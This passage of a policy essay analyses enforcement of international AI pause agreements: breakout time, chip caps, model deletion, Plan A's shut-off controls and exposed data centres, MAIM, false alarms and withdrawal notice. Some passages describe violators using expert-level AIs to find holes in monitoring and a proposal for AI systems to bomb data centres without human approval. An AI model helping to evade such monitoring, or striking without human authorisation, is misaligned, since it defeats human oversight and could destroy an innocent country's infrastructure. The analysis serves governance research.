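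Even with full transparency, regulators might not know what to stop. One sceptic imagines an Indian company publishing a set of training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics then notice that the model also seems cleverer, although the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator must decide whether this is forbidden progress while also handling complaints about a biased European model and a data centre that harms fish. A critic of AI Futures Project's plan adds that each country's bargaining power would determine which practices the others had to ban. A powerful country could then protect a method from a ban even if it shortened everyone's breakout time.

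For breakout time alone, the MIRI approach is better, because a violator cannot use a method that nobody has found or published. But it is hard to enforce, because small banned experiments are hard to spot. Plan A's approach is easier to check but very hard to reverse. Everyone who learns a published method keeps that knowledge whatever the parties agree later, just as Iran kept its experience with advanced centrifuges. Governments unsure which approach to choose could start by restricting publication, since they could relax the rules later but could not take back methods already published.

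### Deleting models when others are public

An agreement can't push a violator's starting point back past the best open-weight models, because no government can recall every downloaded copy. Those models are an estimated six to eight months behind the leading private ones, so if OpenAI and Anthropic deleted their strongest models, a violator would be set back only by about that much.

The proposal adapted from the Iran deal, also from September, would nevertheless delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Its author thinks keeping GPT-6 would leave very little room for error. Deleting these models would also end distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation has helped Chinese companies in particular stay within a generation or two of the leaders.

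Under the same proposal, deleting models could partly substitute for capping chips. In its hypothetical comparison, a pause that kept GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that kept only the older Fable 5.0 and allowed twice as many chips. At that ratio, the country in the example above could keep 80,000 chips instead of 40,000 if it gave up the stronger model. Governments might find this exchange attractive because deleting a file is much cheaper than scrapping a data centre.

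Deletion is also easier to undo. Even if no copy survived, the engineers would remember how they built the model. If training it took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they could train it again on 40,000 chips in about ten weeks. Deletion therefore adds little to breakout time unless the parties also limit chips.

The parties would also have to stop releasing new open models. If the leading companies froze their models and everyone else continued at the recent pace, open models would match the frozen ones within six to eight months. From then on, every country and company could start from the highest level the agreement allowed.

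How much this matters depends on how much more computation a violator would need to turn the best open model into a dangerous one. If training the open model had already taken a fifth of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a violator could build directly on it, the cap would have to fall from 40,000 chips to about 32,000. If the violator needed only to fine-tune it with another 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the cap would have to fall to about 400. No government could confidently rule out a hidden site of that size. Preventing the release of such a model would therefore be worth more than almost any later cut in chips.

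### Lowering the permitted level

Nobody can predict how fast methods will improve, so the parties would have to change the limits over time. In the September proposal's example, the agreement allows models up to Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, while the best open model is only at the level of Model 5. If someone then leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority in charge would consider ordering the deletion of Model 8 and lowering the limit to Model 7. If someone instead released an open model above the limit, deletion would be useless, so the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

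Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests on new models to tell when a limit needs to change. If a model trained with less compute matched an earlier one, an expert panel would lower the limit. If it needed a third as much compute, for example, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might fall to 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. They recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

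Such tests would detect an improvement only after it appeared in a model that testers could examine. A violator that found a better method in secret would not submit its model, so the official estimate of breakout time would stay too high. The panel would know most about published methods, which is one practical argument for Plan A's openness.

Changing the limit might also take too long to keep up with the improvement. Under the MIRI draft, the agreement's technical body could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of banned research if delay would be dangerous. The changes would take effect for 30 days unless the agreement's council objected. That is fast enough for a rule about future training runs, but governments would hesitate to destroy chips because of a change that might last only 30 days. They could store the chips instead, as Iran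 did with its spare centrifuges, but inspectors would have to assume that a violator could plug them back in.

Each reduction would also start a new political fight. A country would have to give up something valuable because of a discovery it might not have made itself, on the advice of experts whose estimates varied widely. Automatic cuts would avoid that fight, but only if the parties accepted the formula in advance and stuck to it when it became burdensome.

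### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and end the United States' lead in AI. An equal cap on chips would also end that lead. *Introducing Plan A* expects China to like this, since China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States could ask for a larger cap than China's, but it would then have the shorter breakout time, and China would have little reason to agree.

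Even a generous cap would be expensive. In Plan A's scenario, demand for robots and chips is so high that permits become the main constraint on growth, and a permit costs about $200,000 per robot. One reader thought the price would be higher. A cap that fell by two-thirds a year would cost far more, and companies would stop investing in data centres they expected to lose.

People who reject a pause altogether argue more broadly that attempts to hold back technology have usually left people poorer and cost lives, and that everyone who wants to stop a particular technology thinks theirs is the exception. They add that delay would postpone cures for diseases and prolong the world's exposure to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. *Introducing Plan A* takes this argument seriously, although it supports slowing down. It concludes that stopping all progress in chips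 and methods could require authoritarian-looking controls or a general economic slowdown, and it prefers a temporary agreement to make AI safe within a decade or two.

This objection is strong against cutting chips and restricting research indefinitely, but weaker against doing so for a few years, especially if the alternative carries even the 10 percent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. But people who think the risk is tiny, or that AI cannot improve fast enough to be dangerous, have no reason to accept these limits, and more precise estimates of breakout time would not change their minds.

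Others fear that controls on chips would lead to surveillance of everyone with a computer. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would cover only specialised chips, which cost far more than a laptop or phone. Combining many small chips works badly, and the largest successful training run across separate locations was only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model.

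That is a good answer today, but it may not remain one as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year at every scale, then in a little over six years a run of that size could match today's leading models. It would take longer if some of the improvements helped only large runs. If small runs did reach that level, governments would have to either monitor ordinary computers or accept that they could no longer keep breakout time long.

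## What an agreement can do when breakout time is short

If governments can't keep breakout time long, they can try to respond faster. Suppose a country under an agreement could break out in eight weeks. Inspectors need three weeks to establish a violation, governments need four to agree on a response, and the response takes two to carry out. That adds up to nine weeks, which is one week too late. If governments had agreed on the response beforehand, they would finish in five weeks, three weeks before the country could break out.

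Saving decision time would not help against a government that seized a million chips, because it could finish a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two weeks, before the inspectors in this example had established anything. Most familiar responses are also too slow. Sanctions on Iran needed at least six months to hurt, so sanctions could punish a breakout of a few weeks but not stop it. Other countries would instead have to cut off the violator's chips, or cancel its advantage by restarting their own work.

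### Responses agreed in advance

The MIRI draft settles some responses in advance. Because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any larger training run, either country can stop a declared run without a meeting. A government that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and only the agreement's technical body can let it resume. This rule would deal with a company that broke the limits without its government's knowledge, but not with a government that ordered the run itself.

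The draft also makes the early steps of a breakout easier to recognise. Parties have 120 days to gather their larger clusters at declared sites. After that, they must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve the move. Moving chips without notice is itself a violation, possibly weeks before anyone trains a model on them. Scher and colleagues add that gathered chips are easier to disable, and that a country that expects others to disable its chips has less reason to attempt a breakout.

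The response to a government that breaks out is much less settled. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries may go on to disrupt the work, but somebody has to judge whether the breakout looks serious enough. The council that runs the agreement starts with two members, the United States and China. It approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where one party suspects cheating. It makes these decisions by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. On the face of it, either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

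Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having the two countries verify and enforce compliance in parallel, so neither depends entirely on the council. But a president would then have to make the decision based on an intelligence report, with only a few weeks to act.

The Iran deal handled this better, because a deadlock in the Security Council brought the old UN sanctions back. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to chips and keep a suspect data centre shut until both countries agreed to reopen it. The MIRI draft does something similar for individual training runs. But a deadlock would end its emergency changes to the limits, which lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

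Governments might still not do what they had promised. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested agreeing on triggers for a slowdown. Supporters and sceptics would list events such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent, and would become more open to a pause if enough of them happened. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would expect people to honour it, since they have rushed past many supposed red lines. Iran's case supports his doubt, because European governments waited years to use a procedure for restoring sanctions that had been ready from the start.

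### Making the gain reversible

Another approach is to stop a country that breaks out from keeping what it gains. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, which could involve a cyberattack or a missile. MAIM needs no treaty. Its supporters hope that countries unable to reach superintelligence alone will have to develop AI on terms that others can accept.

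Plan A writes a similar threat into an agreement and calls it mutually assured compute destruction. Under the agreement, each country deliberately leaves its newest data centres where the other can disable or destroy them. Zvi describes this as a version of MAIM, though under MAIM a country attacks data centres that its rival is trying to protect.

Plan A needs this because the plan lets the world's stock of chips grow, and all of those chips could go into a race if the agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast that race could go. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times as fast) and 14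 hours in 2040 (625 times as fast).

The plan has two ways of taking the chips out of use. One is a shut-off control. American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States, so either country could shut off the other's chips by stopping its messages.

The other is location. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. American forces could not hold a site in Mongolia against the Chinese army, but they could wreck it before they left, so China would gain nothing by seizing it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that sites further from the rival would be more dangerous, because the two countries might fight over them, one might manage to defend its own, or neither might bother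 to destroy the other's.

If the deal collapsed, both countries would fall back on chips kept in "cold storage", in smaller amounts that reflected the balance between them before the deal. They would return to roughly where they started, at least in hardware.

One critic quoted by Zvi can't see Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that their country is a soft target for the United States. Zvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the payment is large enough.

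### Why the threat might fail

#### Copies that survive

Destroying a data centre doesn't delete copies of a model stored elsewhere. Forethought expects a violator to copy out its weights and research continually, long before anyone notices the violation. The violator would also still have its cold storage. If that held a million H100-equivalents, it could give the copied model another 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training in about three and a half hours.

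Plan A's slow connections and searches would make copying harder. But companies must publish new methods even when regulators forbid their use, so a violator could adopt every forbidden method at once.

#### Too little time

A few days' delay in detection would use up much of a two-week breakout and all of a 14-hour one. The violator could also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for holes in the monitoring. Forethought proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because people trying to strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same holes.

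Destroying a violator's data centres could also take too long. The violator might secretly disable the shut-off controls beforehand, disrupt its rival's military operations and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from going near its own data centres.

A third AI power would complicate this. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy part of Europe's compute, but China and Europe could instead break out together.

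#### Reluctance to carry it out

Forethought is most worried that governments could destroy a violator's data centres but would choose not to. If the United States cheated, China could trigger the destruction, and both countries would lose their new data centres, or it could join the race and keep its own. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start an exchange that would destroy both. By the same reasoning, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres, so the United States could cheat without much fear.

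The destruction would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. The United States has 80 percent of the compute in cold storage and China has 8 percent, so China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. An American government that noticed this might fear a collapse less than it should.

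Plan A keeps factories and robots within the rival's reach, as well as chips, because a violator whose factories survived could quickly replace its chips, and if its robots survived, they could rebuild the factories. According to Forethought, carrying out the threat in full would destroy most of the physical economy.

Only a leader firmly convinced that a race would probably end in disaster would order that. The threat to restart work in Gan's model is believable only if the leader thinks the opposite. An agreement could include both threats, so that at least one would be believable whatever a government thought of the risk.

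#### Striking first

If data centres are easy to destroy, a country that violates the agreement can also destroy its rival's. Forethought expects a violator to prepare such an attack and launch it when the rival discovers the violation. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* argues that the AI race gives countries more reason to strike a competitor's AI infrastructure first, and calls MAIM unrealistic. It proposes making AI systems harder to attack. That would make a first strike less tempting, but it would also protect a violator while it finished its work.

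#### False alarms

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually get round human reluctance by bombing data centres when they detect a violation, without a person's approval. This would require extraordinarily good monitoring.

Suppose a country cheats in one year out of 50, and its monitoring system catches 90 percent of violations and gives a false alarm in one honest year out of 20. Over 1,000 years, the system would catch 18 of 20 violations and give 49 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. If two countries were each monitored this way and neither cheated, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 64 percent. An automatic response would therefore probably destroy the data centres of a country that had done nothing wrong within those ten years.

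#### Not building the chips

Forethought leans towards avoiding the problem by banning new chips and chip factories at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. Governments could add chips later if they learned to destroy them reliably, but they would be very reluctant to scrap chips they already had. However, better methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. Plan A also argues that larger models that reason in readable text are safer than smaller ones that don't. Still, starting with fewer chips seems safer when breakout time is short, because it doesn't depend on anyone carrying out a terrible threat.

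### Notice before leaving

A country may also leave an agreement openly, and the other parties can at least require a warning. Finke would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He bases that period on how fast anyone can build a data centre.

In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement, once far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the limit soon enough to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but Finke uses about four months, the shortest time in which anyone has completed a leading company's data centre.

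The four months therefore protect the country that leaves, which can't risk waiting longer, while the countries that stay would prefer a longer notice period. If a party gave notice and then needed two weeks to train a prohibited model, the others would have four and a half months' warning. On the Iran deal's timetable, that would be enough time to restore UN sanctions but not enough for the sanctions to hurt.

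Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined the agreement, and that some countries outside it have much less AI capability but still enough to matter. He also assumes that members can't shut off one another's chips, and can't reliably predict or prevent growth in compute elsewhere. The compute limit is roughly what one American data centre now contributes to a leading training run.

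A stricter limit would undermine the four-month figure. A thousand H100s could complete a run at the MIRI draft's limit in 29 days, and they draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling. An outsider could probably put them in an existing building, and so might need almost no construction time. Finke acknowledges that building times could shorten if the agreement restricted smaller data centres.

Four months is fairly short notice for a treaty. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010 require longer. Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't necessarily keep countries in the agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after certain fundamental changes that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up could be one.

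The members would need to keep inspecting throughout the notice period, since a country about to leave has good reason to prepare. A party that intends to cheat won't give notice at all. If a country does give notice, the others might dispute whether the circumstances were extraordinary. The United Nations still doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

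### What each option needs

| Option | Fast detection | Trust in the finding | Physical access | If the violation is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions agreed in advance | Yes, and still too slow to stop a breakout of weeks | By every government that imposes them | No | Likely to fail |
| Inspectors refuse a training run | No, because the developer declares it | By one country's inspectors | Yes, at the site | Works, but only for declared runs |
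| Temporary shut-off | Within days or hours | By the country that holds the control | Yes, to install and check the controls | Can work, because it is reversible |
| Destruction of data centres | Within days or hours | Very high, by the leader who orders it | Yes, sites within the rival's reach | Likely to fail |
| Sabotage under MAIM | Before the project succeeds | By the attacking government | No inspectors, but a way to attack | Risks an attack by mistake |
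| Notice period | No | None | No | Not relevant, since the country announces its exit |

Suppose power use at a declared data centre jumps for two days while the monitoring equipment is offline. It could be a breakout or a fault. Governments would argue about sanctions, and no sensible leader would destroy most of two economies over it. One critic of Plan A points out that in the plan's own accounts of how it could fail, the monitoring often works and the people responsible explain away the alarm.

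A temporary shut-off suits this case best. At $2 an hour for each chip, stopping a million chips for three days would cost about $144 million, while replacing them at $40,000 each would cost $40 billion. Inspectors could use the three days to check the site. A country might abuse the shut-off to slow its rival, so the agreement could require any country that orders one to switch off the same number of its own chips.
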